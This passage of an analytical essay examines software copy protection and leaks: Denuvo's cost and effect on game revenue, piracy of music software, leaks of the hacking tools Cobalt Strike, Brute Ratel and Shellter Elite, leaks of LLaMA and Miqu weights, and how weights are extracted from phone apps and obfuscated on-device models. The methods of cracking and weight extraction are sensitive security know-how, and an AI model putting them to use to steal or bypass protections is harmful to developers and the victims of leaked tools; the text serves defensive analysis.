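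News reports also give two averages, 15 and 20 percent, but disagree about what they measure. heise online says they are the mean and median losses of cracked games over the first twelve weeks. TechSpot says the 15 percent is the average share of total revenue that Denuvo protected across all the games, which fits the other results better. Most of the games stayed uncracked for at least twelve weeks, so the median game kept the full 20 percent, while games cracked sooner kept less and lowered the mean. For example, if 60 percent of games saved 20 percent of their revenue and the rest saved 7.5 percent on average, the median would be 20 percent and the mean 15.

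The figure for the release week is the least certain. An anonymous commenter in the online discussion *But removing Denuvo DRM after 12 weeks* counted at most 18 games cracked within two weeks, and wrote that Volckmann had extended a fitted curve to estimate losses from even earlier cracks. The commenter also objected that a review from a country with low prices counts as much as any other, although the sale brings in less.

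Crack dates may also be less random than they look. If crackers prefer heavily advertised games, and sales of those games drop unusually fast once the advertising stops, the study's estimate of losses from cracks would include part of a decline that would have happened anyway. Price and review scores would not reveal this problem.

### The publisher's sum

The value of a lock to a publisher is the revenue it saves in each week that it holds, added together:

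Revenue saved = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ

Here r is the revenue the product would earn in a given week without piracy, d is the share of that revenue that piracy would displace, and n is the number of weeks before the crack.

If a game would earn $50 million uncracked, a crack in the first week costs the publisher 20 percent, or $10 million. A crack after the sixth week costs 5 percent, or $2.5 million. The delay saves the publisher $7.5 million, which is 15 percent of that $50 million.

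If piracy always displaces 20 percent of weekly revenue, these figures imply that the game earns $37.5 million of its $50 million in the first six weeks. A design program that earned $50 million evenly over five years would take in only about $1.15 million in six weeks. The same delay would save it about $230,000, roughly a thirtieth of what it saves the game.

The share of sales lost to piracy is also far smaller than the share of players who use pirated copies. Rüegg, in *If the copy protection of a game is cracked, revenue drops*, recalls that Ubisoft's chief executive once put piracy at 93 to 95 percent of PC games. Suppose that 95 of every 100 copies are pirated and that piracy has cut sales by 20 percent. Without piracy, 6.25 copies would have sold instead of five, so only about one pirate in 76 would have bought the game. If the piracy estimate was too high, as Rüegg thinks possible,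 the proportion would be larger.

### Denuvo's price

Denuvo does not publish its prices, but in 2020 a ransomware group called Egregor stole documents from the German game developer Crytek and leaked them. They included what appears to be a contract covering Crysis Remastered and a planned remaster of its sequel. TechSpot lists the fees:

| Item | Fee |
|---|---|
| Anti-tamper protection for one game, first 12 months | €60,000 |
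| "Unique encryption" for the same game | €80,000 |
| Each further month, if Crytek wants it | €2,000 |
| Sales of 500,000 copies | €60,000 |
| Each additional platform | €10,000 |
| Each first activation on WeGame, a Chinese store | €0.40 |

News sites read some of the terms differently. TechSpot treats the €60,000 sales fee as due whenever the game reaches 500,000 copies, while Gamepressure's *We Know How Much Crytek Pays for DRM in Crysis Remastered* says it applies only if the game passes that number of activations in its first 30 days. The sites also disagree about a €126,000 figure in the contract. DSOGaming reads it as a reduced fee if the game came out before its planned date of March 31, 2021, while Gamepressure reads it as an installment due on that day.

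On either reading, Denuvo was cheap for a big game. A publisher that sold more than 500,000 copies and added one platform would pay €210,000, or about $250,000 at the time. The $7.5 million saved in the example is about 30 times that fee. If Denuvo saved the average 15 percent of revenue, a game would need about €933,000 in revenue to cover the basic €140,000 fee. Other publishers may pay quite different prices, since this was one contract for remasters of old games.

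Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, and Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* called longer contracts a waste of money. Crytek's terms make this less clear. The basic fee already covered a full year, so removing Denuvo after twelve weeks would not have reduced it. If sales of the $50 million game kept falling at the same rate, about $3 million in revenue would still be to come after week twelve, and a crack would cost the publisher roughly $600,000 of that. Early removal would be worthwhile only if the publisher gained more than $600,000 from buyers who dislike Denuvo, saved that much in other costs, or expected a crack soon anyway.

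### Support, performance and ratings

The license fee does not cover the work of dealing with customers whose legitimate copies fail. Crytek's license terms for Crysis Remastered warned buyers of possible installation limits and online activation, and each of these restrictions creates some support calls.

The effect on performance is harder to estimate. Denuvo denies that it slows games down, but some game developers have contradicted this, according to Rüegg. The effect probably varies from game to game.

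Customers appear to punish publishers in reviews for using copy protection. Zike Cao of the Rotterdam School of Management studied user ratings on the review site Metacritic and found that Denuvo led to significantly lower scores. The paper's title, which begins "Revenge after 'Freebies' Are Gone?", suggests that some of the angry reviewers may have hoped to play without paying. If so, their anger costs the publisher little revenue unless it puts off paying customers.

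Volckmann's estimate does not include sales lost in this way. All 86 games had Denuvo, so people who refuse to buy any game with Denuvo are missing from the sales of both cracked and uncracked games. An unprotected game would be cracked at once and earn 80 percent of its potential revenue, while one with average protection would earn about 95 percent. By a rough calculation, Denuvo would stop paying for itself only if it drove away about 16 percent of buyers, or one in six. We can't tell from forum complaints whether that many people stay away.

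### Which locks reduced piracy of music software

Studies of other software find a weaker connection between the strength of the lock and the amount of piracy. Djekic and Loebbecke (2005), in *The Impact of Technical Copy Protection and Internet Services Usage*, surveyed users of sequencers, which are programs for composing and arranging music. These products suited the question because their makers used so many different locks. In late 2003 the researchers received 219 complete questionnaires from musicians they had emailed and 575 from members of online message boards. They calculated the share of installations without a license:

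| Protection | Products | Email group | Message boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Cakewalk Sonar, Synapse Orion | 25% | 16% |
| Disc check | MOTU Digital Performer | 24% | 18% |
| Check of several discs | Propellerheads Reason | 33% | 35% |
| Activation with a number unique to each installation | ImageLine Fruityloops | 50% | 29% |
| Dongle | Steinberg Cubase and Nuendo, Apple Logic | 19% | 20% |
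| Expansion card | Digidesign Pro Tools | 7% | 9% |

In both groups, the product with activation was pirated more than those with only a serial number, although activation should have been harder to defeat. Only one product used activation, so this is weak evidence about activation in general. Piracy rates also differed widely between products with the same type of lock. Cubase and Logic both needed a dongle, but 27 percent of Cubase installations were unlicensed in each group, compared with 12 to 14 percent for Logic. Sonar had only a serial number, and its piracy rate was 9 percent among message board members. Readers of a British magazine had voted Sonar the best sequencer of 2003, and Djekic and Loebbecke suggest that people may be more willing to pay for software they value.

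The expansion card did best because it processed sound as well as serving as the key, so removing the license check was not enough to crack the software. Djekic and Loebbecke recommend this design but note that the vendor has to develop, produce and support the hardware.

Djekic and Loebbecke then used a regression to allow for income, hours of use, professional need and internet habits. In the email group, hardware protection multiplied the odds that a copy was legal by 2.3. If 70 percent of copies would otherwise be legal, that raises the share to 84 percent. Among message board members, it multiplied the odds by about 1.5, which would raise the share from 70 to 77 percent. This second estimate was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but it still points to a modest benefit, so they went too far in concluding that hardware protection made no difference in that group.

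Such a benefit pays only if the added sales cover the price of the protection. One commercial dongle license cost $50, including the device. The vendor of a $500 program would need to sell about 11 percent more copies to cover that. If every additional legal copy were a sale, sales would rise by about 21 percent based on the email group's figures, enough to pay for the dongle, and by slightly less than 11 percent based on the message boards' figures, which is just short of enough. But some people who can't pirate a program will use a different program instead of buying it.

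Message board members used file-sharing networks more, and heavier users of these networks were much less likely to have a legal copy. This may explain why hardware protection appeared to matter less to them, since a dongle hinders someone copying a friend's program but not someone downloading a crack. Causation could also run the other way, because people who want free software have a reason to join file-sharing networks.

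The survey is limited because it relied on volunteers reporting their own piracy. Some of its percentages also conflict. Digital Performer was the only product listed with a disc check, but the paper gives its piracy rate as 16 percent in both groups, lower than either rate for disc checks in the table.

*Software piracy prevention through digital rights management systems* (Djekic and Loebbecke, 2005) advised publishers to sell online without physical keys, since none of these keys had prevented piracy. That is a demanding test, because protection that only reduces piracy can still be profitable.

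In *Preventive and Deterrent Controls for Software Piracy*, Gopal and Sanders (1997) found in a mathematical model that preventive measures, which make copying harder, reduced the publisher's profits, while deterrent measures, which threaten consequences, could increase them. Volckmann's results are an exception for games whose sales come very early, at least while the protection holds.

Piracy may also affect what developers produce later. *Does piracy lead to product abandonment or stimulate new product development* examined a large outbreak of piracy in a mobile app store. Developers released fewer small improvements, such as bug fixes, but no fewer major revisions, and the outbreak was associated with more new products afterwards. A calculation based only on lost sales omits these effects, not all of which support stronger protection.

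In a survey by IMSTA, a music software trade association, customers' most popular form of protection was serial numbers, which are among the easiest to defeat. Respondents could choose several methods, and 75 percent liked serial numbers, compared with 30 percent for hardware dongles and 17 percent for challenge and response.

### What an attacker spends

A pirate can copy a film by recording the screen, but needs a working version of a game's program because a game responds to its player. Specialized groups typically produce these working versions, as the Polish research institute IBS (2020) points out.

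Few attackers record their hours. The known figures mix working time, time on the calendar and money:

| Target | Known effort |
|---|---|
| Denuvo in Hogwarts Legacy | Several months of analysis by one researcher |
| Five Denuvo games in September 2026 | At least 21 days between releases, or about four days per game if voices38 did all the work then |
| Cubase SX 3 | At most about seven months from release to crack, with no reliable count of hours |
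| White-box programs in the 2021 WhibOx contest | At most 35 hours each |
| Small programs with light protection | Minutes of an AI agent's time and up to about $10 |

Labor is the largest expense in cracking a difficult target. At an assumed €1,000 a day, 60 days of expert work would cost €60,000, and four days would cost €4,000. Even €60,000 is far less than the $10 million that a crack in the first week could cost the publisher of a $50 million game.

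The other expenses are smaller. A cracker usually needs at least one genuine copy to study. At $70 each, the 26 games in Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38 would cost $1,820. An ordinary gaming computer is enough for most of the work, though using AI agents may add computing costs.

Crackers used to face little legal risk. Wilson notes in *Denuvo is suing someone for cracking their DRM* that companies often pursue leakers and cheat makers, but rarely crackers. A cracker's expected penalty is the chance of being identified multiplied by the size of the penalty. Denuvo's suit may have increased that chance, although the company has yet to identify voices38.

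The group behind the hypervisor bypasses quit after the lawsuit, while voices38 carried on. Crackers may react differently because some enjoy the fight and others have a job or a family to protect.

### Why a few unpaid people mattered so much

A crack can save players millions of dollars, but the cracker can collect almost none of it. Anyone who buys the cracked copy can give it away, so the price soon falls to zero. The cracker is left with status among other pirates, the pleasure of solving a hard problem and any donations. Few people with the necessary skill would choose these rewards over a salary.

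As a result, very few people produce cracks that everyone can use. Suppose publishers release 30 protected games a year, each able to earn $50 million, and one cracker breaks eight of them in their first week. If each of those cracks costs the publishers $10 million, they lose $80 million a year to one person. If that person falls ill or loses interest, the publishers keep the $80 million, and their sales reports would make the protection look better even though it hadn't improved.

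Selling a way around protection works when the seller can keep control of something customers need. SlySoft sold copying software that needed constant updates for new discs, and pay-television pirates sold reprogrammed cards. Such businesses can afford staff, so they depend less on one person's enthusiasm. An organization that breaks protection for its own use does not need customers. If stolen model weights would save it $10 million, it could spend €60,000 on an expert and keep the results private.

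Whether anyone tries to crack a program depends on demand for the crack. A program that an expert could crack in five days may remain intact for ten years if nobody would gain even five days' wages from cracking it. Another that would take 60 days may be cracked within months because a crack is worth a lot of money. Ranking the two programs' protection by how long it lasted would put the weaker one first.

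That kind of safety disappears when the product becomes more valuable or easier to crack. By September 2026, better tools had apparently made even the eleven-year-old Metal Gear Solid V worth a few days of voices38's time.

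## Leaks by authorized recipients: security tools and language models

A vendor can also lose control of a program without anyone cracking it, when an approved customer shares a copy or has one stolen. This has happened to makers of security tools and language models, even when they chose customers carefully because the product could do serious harm.

### Cobalt Strike

Companies hire specialists called red teams to attack their networks and find weaknesses before real intruders do. Many red teams use Cobalt Strike, a commercial program from 2012 that simulates what an intruder does after getting in. On each computer it enters, the team installs a small program called a Beacon, which carries out commands sent from the team's Cobalt Strike server. The software works equally well in a real attack, so its owner, Fortra, vets buyers and holds them to usage restrictions and export controls.

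Criminals have used pirated and unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike since the mid-2010s, according to Britain's National Crime Agency. In November 2020 someone posted the source code of version 4.0 on GitHub, as Thomas recounts in *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground*. By late 2022 Google had found 34 cracked releases. According to Security Affairs, they ranged from a 2012 version to 4.7, then the newest, so copies had leaked repeatedly. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) mentions that criminals steal older versions, but names no customer whose copy was stolen.

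Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike were as powerful as the paid ones but harder to upgrade, according to a Google engineer quoted in Bitdefender's *34 cracked versions of Cobalt Strike hacking tool found in the wild*. Attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service in 2021 and took over more than 80 percent of its IT system. Microsoft linked ransomware groups that used cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. It also saw hackers acting for the governments of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies.

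Fortra could not disable these copies, but it could try to shut down the servers that criminals ran them on, because a Beacon that loses its server receives no more commands. On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that shares information about threats to healthcare, to disrupt those servers. The three organizations could notify internet providers and national response teams, who would help take the servers offline. Microsoft said it fully expected the criminals to try to start again.

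In the largest single action, the National Crime Agency led an international police operation in the last week of June 2024 against 690 Cobalt Strike servers at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of the servers (86 percent) were offline.

In 2025 Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorized copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80 percent in two years. Fortra gave no counts and did not describe its method. ITPro reported that the figure refers to copies observed daily, which suggests that Fortra counted the servers running at any one time, not all the copies criminals have.

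Faster takedowns alone could produce such a fall, even if criminals started as many servers as before. Suppose they start 100 servers a week and each runs for five weeks, so that about 500 are running on any given day. If takedowns cut the average life to one week, only about 100 are running, 80 percent fewer. Fortra reported that takedowns came, on average, within a week of detection in the United States and within two weeks worldwide. Some criminals may also have switched to other tools as security products got better at detecting Cobalt Strike. The fall probably still prevented real harm, since a server that runs for one week can control fewer victims than one that runs for five.

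A developer whose model leaked would have fewer servers to track down. Criminals using Cobalt Strike have to connect to their victims over the internet, which lets investigators find their servers. Someone running leaked weights on a private computer may not need to connect to anyone.

### Brute Ratel

Brute Ratel, a competitor to Cobalt Strike that went on sale in December 2020, had stronger license controls. It needed an activation key to start, and its developer, Chetan Nayak, checked buyers and could revoke their licenses. Nayak insisted that criminals could not pirate or abuse it as they had Cobalt Strike.

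Attackers first used licensed copies of Brute Ratel. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Brute Ratel*, some passed the checks by setting up fake American companies, and others bought licenses from customers' disgruntled employees. In July 2022 the security company Sophos found Brute Ratel in a ransomware attack. Nayak could still trace leaked licenses at this stage, because the programs that Brute Ratel installs on a victim's computer reveal whose license the attacker used. Nayak traced one license to a customer whose employee had leaked it, and revoked it.

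This stopped working once someone cracked the program. On September 13, 2022, an unknown person uploaded a full copy of version 1.2.2 to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware and shares them with security researchers. Nayak accused a rival security firm of leaking it. *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* (BushidoToken, 2022) calls that accusation unfounded and disproven. A Russian-speaking group removed the license check, and by the end of the month criminals were sharing the crack on several of their most popular forums.

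Brute Ratel did not become the next Cobalt Strike, although many people expected it to. Gallagher reports in *The Phantom Menace* that Sophos detected Brute Ratel fewer than 20 times in its customers' systems between September 2022 and March 2023, excluding tests and simulations. It detected Cobalt Strike thousands of times in the same period. Sophos probably missed some uses, because its products often block an attack as generic malware before anyone can identify the tool.

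Gallagher suggests several reasons. Criminals already had free copies of Cobalt Strike, and some disliked Brute Ratel's interface. The upload also gave security companies a copy to study, so they quickly learned to detect the tool. Nayak's changes to later versions may have prevented further cracks, though criminal sellers still offered a recent version for $4,000, about $1,000 more than Nayak charged. So a leak may do only limited damage if good substitutes exist and defenders can adapt. A leaked AI model would likewise attract less use if a freely available one were about as capable.

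### Shellter Elite

Shellter Elite disguises programs so that security software does not recognize them. The Shellter Project, which develops it, vets the companies that buy it and restricts sales by country. Version 11.0 came out on April 16, 2025. Criminals soon used it to hide malware that steals passwords and other data. Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* describes one sample that contained a start date of April 27, 11 days after the release. By May 16, someone was offering the program for sale on a forum.

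Every file that Shellter Elite disguises contains the user's license expiry time, to a fraction of a second. Five samples from different campaigns had the same expiry time, on the evening of April 17, 2026, and Elastic Security Labs inferred that the criminals had probably acquired a single copy. If the license ran for a year, the customer bought it the day after the release, and criminals were using it ten days later.

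The Shellter Project confirmed that a company that had recently bought licenses leaked its copy. According to SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks*, Shellter could identify the customer only after Elastic supplied samples in July. Shellter accused Elastic of knowing about the problem for months without telling it. Elastic wrote in its report that it identified the campaigns in mid-June.

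The Shellter Project could still withhold the next version from the customer, but only because it had postponed the launch for unrelated reasons.

The expiry date also limited the damage. The code checks the license in 28 places, which probably correspond to 28 features, and skips those features after April 17, 2026. The check uses the clock on the victim's computer, so criminals could not avoid the deadline by changing the date on their own machines. But someone could still crack the check, and even if nobody did, the criminals had almost a year. The Shellter Project had no evident way to bring the date forward in files already circulating.

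### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta's LLaMA had no such deadline. Meta released this group of language models in February 2023 for noncommercial research. It approved applicants case by case, including academics and people in government, civil society and industrial laboratories, and let them download the weights. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that someone posted the model on the message board 4chan on March 3, about a week after Meta began taking requests. The post used BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta could not stop the copying by shutting down one server.

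Meta did not deny the leak, and said some people had tried to get around the approval process. It appeared to be asking websites to remove copies, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, and at least one page went offline. In a letter published by the US Senate (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the spread of the model regrettable but predictable, given its "seemingly minimal protections". They asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own systems instead.

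The letter also mentions Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA. They took it down shortly after launch because it gave false and troubling answers. Stanford could do this because it ran the chatbot itself, while Meta had no comparable control over LLaMA.

On about January 28, 2024, someone posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Early tests put it close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reports that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed it was a Mistral model leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. Mistral had finished the model's main training the day it released a different model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the leak came at most about four months later.

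Mensch did not publicly demand that Hugging Face remove Miqu, and apparently commented that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because Miqu was an old model and the company was already working on better ones. The leaked version was quantized, meaning Mistral had stored the weights less precisely so the model could run on smaller computers. Within days another user produced an unquantized version, and a machine learning researcher predicted that people would soon improve the model with further training. A developer trying to withdraw a leaked model may therefore have to deal with modified versions as well as exact copies.

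### Tracing a leaked copy

Miqu also contained a watermark, a hidden mark that shows where a model came from. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used it to identify the customer. Analytics India Magazine reported that the person who leaked LLaMA left in a unique identifier meant for tracing leaks, and that Meta took no visible action over the next few days. No other source confirms this.

A watermark that is the same in every copy can prove who made a model but not which customer leaked it. To identify the customer, the developer has to mark each copy differently, and most methods require extra training for each one. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, avoid this for models that contain many small networks called experts and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Their method has three stages:

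1. The developer trains a set of small changes to the weights. Each change makes the model send a secret phrase to particular experts, and has little effect on ordinary text.
2. The developer assigns each customer a code, such as 31020501, and adds the matching changes to that customer's copy without further training.
3. If a copy leaks, the developer enters the secret phrases and reads the code from the experts that respond. If the developer can only use the copy through someone else's website, the probabilities of the words it produces also reveal the code.

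In this example, each of the eight digits has six possible values, so the developer needs to train only 48 changes, which can be combined into about 1.7 million different codes.

In tests on five models, Liu and colleagues identified the right customer up to 100 percent of the time from the weights and at least 98.8 percent of the time from the outputs alone. Several customers could try to obscure their codes by averaging their copies, the weakness that Biddle and colleagues pointed out in 2002. The method resists this up to a number of colluding customers that depends partly on the codes the developer chooses. It also assumes that the thief can't afford to train an equivalent model or copy the original's behavior at scale. That may be true of a small company but not of a government or a rival AI developer.

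Even a correct match only identifies whose copy leaked. An intruder may have stolen it from the customer, or an employee may have taken it against orders. The developer can sue the customer or refuse to supply the next model, and the prospect of either may make customers more careful, but neither stops the leaked copy from running.

### Approved companies and their employees

A vendor usually vets a company, but everyone there with access to the product can leak it. If n people have access and each has a probability p of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming that they act independently. Careful vetting lowers p, but n grows with every new customer. If p is 1 in 2,000 and each customer gives 50 people access, the chance of a leak is about 26 percent with 12 customers and about 63 percent with 40.

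Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 when it limited Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to about 40 companies. Members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using information from an earlier data breach. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who thought that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen.

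The group used the model on someone else's servers, reportedly for about two weeks and not for cyberattacks. There is no report that it obtained the weights, so the headline's word "leaked" is misleading, and Anthropic could still cut the group off. Anthropic said it had seen no sign of activity beyond the contractor's systems (SiliconANGLE (2026)).

### Leaks that never became public

All these cases became known because someone posted a copy, used it against victims who could examine the malware, or talked to a reporter. The Shellter Project learned of its leak only after a security company had found the traces. A customer that secretly kept using a model after its contract ended, or passed the weights to a government, might leave nothing for outsiders to find.

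The number of customers who kept their copies safe is also unknown. The Shellter Project said its vetting had prevented such incidents for more than two years before the 2025 leak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries*, but it could only count the incidents it knew about. Without a count of leaks or customers, nobody can calculate how often an approved customer leaks a product. As with cracks of professional software, famous cases make leaks seem more common than they are, while hidden ones have the opposite effect.

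After Miqu, no leak of restricted weights by an authorized recipient seems to have attracted similar attention through late 2026. Developers may have become better at choosing customers or marking copies. But fewer customers may have had restricted weights to leak, because many developers either keep their best models on their own servers or publish the weights for everyone.

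## Locks on AI models already in customers' hands

Companies have been putting proprietary AI models on customers' devices for years, mostly inside phone apps, and researchers have repeatedly copied them. Newer locks protect language models in customers' own data centers. The strongest rely on special hardware and constant contact with the supplier, but they have a short track record.

### Models inside phone apps

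*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found AI models in 1,468 of them. In 602 of these apps (41 percent), the models were not encrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them. The models were small by today's standards and did jobs such as recognizing faces and reading identity cards.

Encryption often failed too. Sun and colleagues selected 82 apps with encrypted models, got the AI function to run in 29, and recovered the models from 18 of those, or 62 percent. Most of these apps left the decrypted weights readable in the phone's memory. One lending app encrypted its models, packed them into a single file and then encrypted that file, but the decrypted weights still ended up in memory. The same 18 models appeared in 347 apps.

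The 62 percent is a rough guide to how often encryption failed. Sun and colleagues favored widely used models and could not test apps that required, for example, a local bank account. They also deliberately used simple methods, so a more skilled attacker might have recovered more.

Many of the models came from specialist suppliers that licensed them to app makers. One supplier, Face++, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a license that worked offline, but could not control how many devices used the model. Some suppliers' software checked a license file before decrypting the model, but app makers shipped that file unprotected. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies using the same license, including one license shared by 12 companies. Some of this sharing was probably illegal, and none of it required attacking the encryption.

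Protection had not improved much by 2024. For *SoK* (2024), Nayan, Guo and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onward and found 16,500 models. They could copy 49 percent of the models directly, or 34 percent counting identical models once. The share they could copy rose over the period.

Nayan and colleagues also tried to recover ten encrypted models from memory and got nothing usable. Some apps would not run with their research tool, and others required a foreign phone number or a bank account. The tool had trouble recognizing where a model began and ended in memory. These problems make it harder to copy thousands of models automatically, but they would not necessarily stop someone who wanted one model and had an account with the app.

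An attacker may not need to extract the weights to use a model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of 61 studies, describes a tool that reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83 percent. The tool identified the parts of each app needed to run the model and reused them, getting around restrictions such as license checks. This is similar to a software bypass because the app itself decrypts the model.

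*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of AI on phones, finds that existing defenses give only partial protection, but that many published attacks depend on strong assumptions about how developers deploy their models.

### Models built into phones and browsers

Apple ships hundreds of small models with its operating systems, for tasks such as sorting text messages and predicting when a battery will finish charging. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files and related items and found readable weights in 368, about a third. The true number may be somewhat lower, because 43 of the 281 separate weight files counted as readable passed only a weak test.

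Apple may not consider the weights of a message filter worth hiding, so this result is poor evidence of how well Apple could protect a valuable model. The result also does not cover Apple's main language model. Outside developers can choose whether to encrypt the models in their apps, and attackers can extract and reuse the unencrypted ones with some work, according to Securing's *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*.

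Google's Chrome browser goes further than most phone apps because it can also remove a model. Chrome downloads Gemini Nano, a small language model, when a website or browser feature first needs it. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome deletes the model if the computer runs low on disk space, if an employer's policy disables the feature, or if the user has not met other conditions for 30 days. It can do this even while someone is using the model. Google told Android Authority that it was adding a setting that lets users delete the file.

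Chrome can delete only the copy of Gemini Nano that it manages. PromptLayer's *gemini-nano*, an entry in a catalog of AI models, lists a version that someone extracted from Chrome and posted on Hugging Face. Other software can run that version, and a change to Chrome would not affect it. Microsoft had the same problem with pirated copies of Windows that never installed its updates.

Many phones offer stronger protection through a secure area that the processor isolates from the rest of the system. *TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes protecting language models with one such area, Arm's TrustZone, because encrypting only the model file leaves the weights readable in ordinary memory while the model runs. But secure areas usually have too little memory and computing power for a whole language model. Several research designs therefore run the light calculations there and send the heavy ones to the phone's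 ordinary graphics processor, with the weights disguised.

The heavy calculations mostly multiply an input X by a table of weights W. The secure area could hide W by adding a table of random numbers, R. The graphics processor would calculate X(W + R), and the secure area would subtract XR to get XW. This hides the weights well, but calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so using the graphics processor saves the secure area no work.

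Designers instead use disguises that take little computation to remove, such as reordering the columns of W, multiplying each column by a number, or adding a table with a simple structure. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, computing XW takes about 17 million multiplications for each input, while removing one typical disguise of the last kind takes about 65,000.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that these lightweight disguises all leave too much of the original pattern intact. Doubling the column (3, 4), for example, gives (6, 8), which still points in the same direction. If the developer adapted the secret model from a public one, an attacker can compare the two.

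Zhou and colleagues tested their attack on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights and built copies that performed about as well as the originals. They then designed a stronger disguise, against which the attack produced copies that were on average no better than ones an attacker could make just by asking the model questions. They did not test this disguise against an attack designed to defeat it. A developer that trained its model from scratch would be less exposed to the original attack, because no public version would exist for comparison.

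### Gemini on customers' premises

Data centers can use larger processors that protect a whole model. In April 2025, Google announced that customers would be able to run Gemini models on their own premises through Google Distributed Cloud (Shirodkar, 2025). Google offers a connected version and an air-gapped one, which has no link to outside networks. Google's partner Cirrascale sells both.

Google describes how the connected version works:

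1. The customer buys a server that matches Google's specification exactly, a Dell machine with eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors, and gives Google its identification details.
2. A Google technician visits to install the software.
3. The model runs in confidential virtual machines, which use processor features to keep the rest of the server from reading their memory.
4. The server proves to Google which software it is running. This process, called remote attestation, relies on a key in the processor and a service from Intel.
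5. The server stays in contact with Google. If it loses contact for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until contact returns.

Google says the third and fourth steps protect the weights and the customer's prompts while the model is in use. This is a large improvement on most phone apps, which leave the weights in ordinary memory.

The fifth step resembles the periodic checks in Microsoft 365 and some Denuvo games, but the deadline is minutes instead of weeks. If Google refused to continue the exchange, the model would presumably stop within about half an hour. That is close to revocation in the strict sense, although Google describes the shutdown as a response to lost contact and does not mention using it against a customer.

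Such a short deadline makes the customer more dependent on the network. If builders cut a company's internet cable at 9 a.m. and repairs take until 5 p.m., the model is unavailable from about 9:30 until the repair is finished. A failure at Google that lasted as long as Microsoft's 2007 validation fault could stop every customer's model for most of a day.

The customer may also still have the files after a shutdown. The server's specification includes six large drives for the virtual machines' data. If those drives hold an encrypted copy of the weights, as seems likely, it will still be there after the virtual machines stop. Google does not explain in its description of the service who holds the decryption key or how it would erase the files at the end of a contract.

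The models on offer limit what a thief could gain. Google's documentation for the connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a family that Google designed for speed and low cost. In April 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a preview of newer Flash models on Nvidia's later Blackwell processors. These models are valuable, but Google can sell this service without delivering its most capable model.

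### The air-gapped version

Customers with the strictest secrecy rules want a system with no outside connection. Sambi says the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies. Gemini was available on it before the April 2026 announcement.

The 30-minute rule cannot work at an air-gapped site, because the server cannot contact Google. Sambi's announcement does not explain whether or how Google could withdraw a model from such a site. It mentions no expiry date, local license server or procedure for removing the weights.

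Google could give the customer a license that expires and have someone carry in a new one every few months. It could also put a license server inside the customer's network, much as engineering firms do with FlexNet, or require the customer to return the hardware. An expiring license could stop the model without the customer's help if the software and its clock were secure, but Google would have to wait for the expiry date. Returning the hardware would require the customer to cooperate.

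Air-gapped systems are the hardest to withdraw remotely, and the customers who most want them include governments. A government may be more willing than an anonymous gamer to follow a contract, but a developer could hardly enforce that contract against a foreign government that decided to keep the model.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has put models on other organizations' computers in two ways, but neither shows how it would withdraw a model from an ordinary company. In January 2025 it announced that it would run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and has strict security of its own. That August it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models that anyone can download and run, with no lock.

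### Locks made only of software

Google's method requires particular processors and a constant connection. Other suppliers sell or propose locks that also work on ordinary computers.

Irdeto, the company that owns Denuvo, sells one for AI models in products such as cars, games and medical devices. Irdeto's *AI model protection to enable digital rights management* lists its main features:

- It ties a model to particular processors, security chips or versions of the operating system.
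- It limits how long or how much a customer can use the model.
- It runs models in a restricted environment that accepts only approved ones.
- It lets the supplier monitor licenses and activations.

Irdeto's system is close to a node-locked license with an expiry date and anti-tamper code around it. Irdeto says the system prevents a model from running on unauthorized machines even if someone copies or reverse-engineers the file. That is plausible while the weights are encrypted or the model needs Irdeto's software, but it would not hold for someone who obtained the unencrypted weights.

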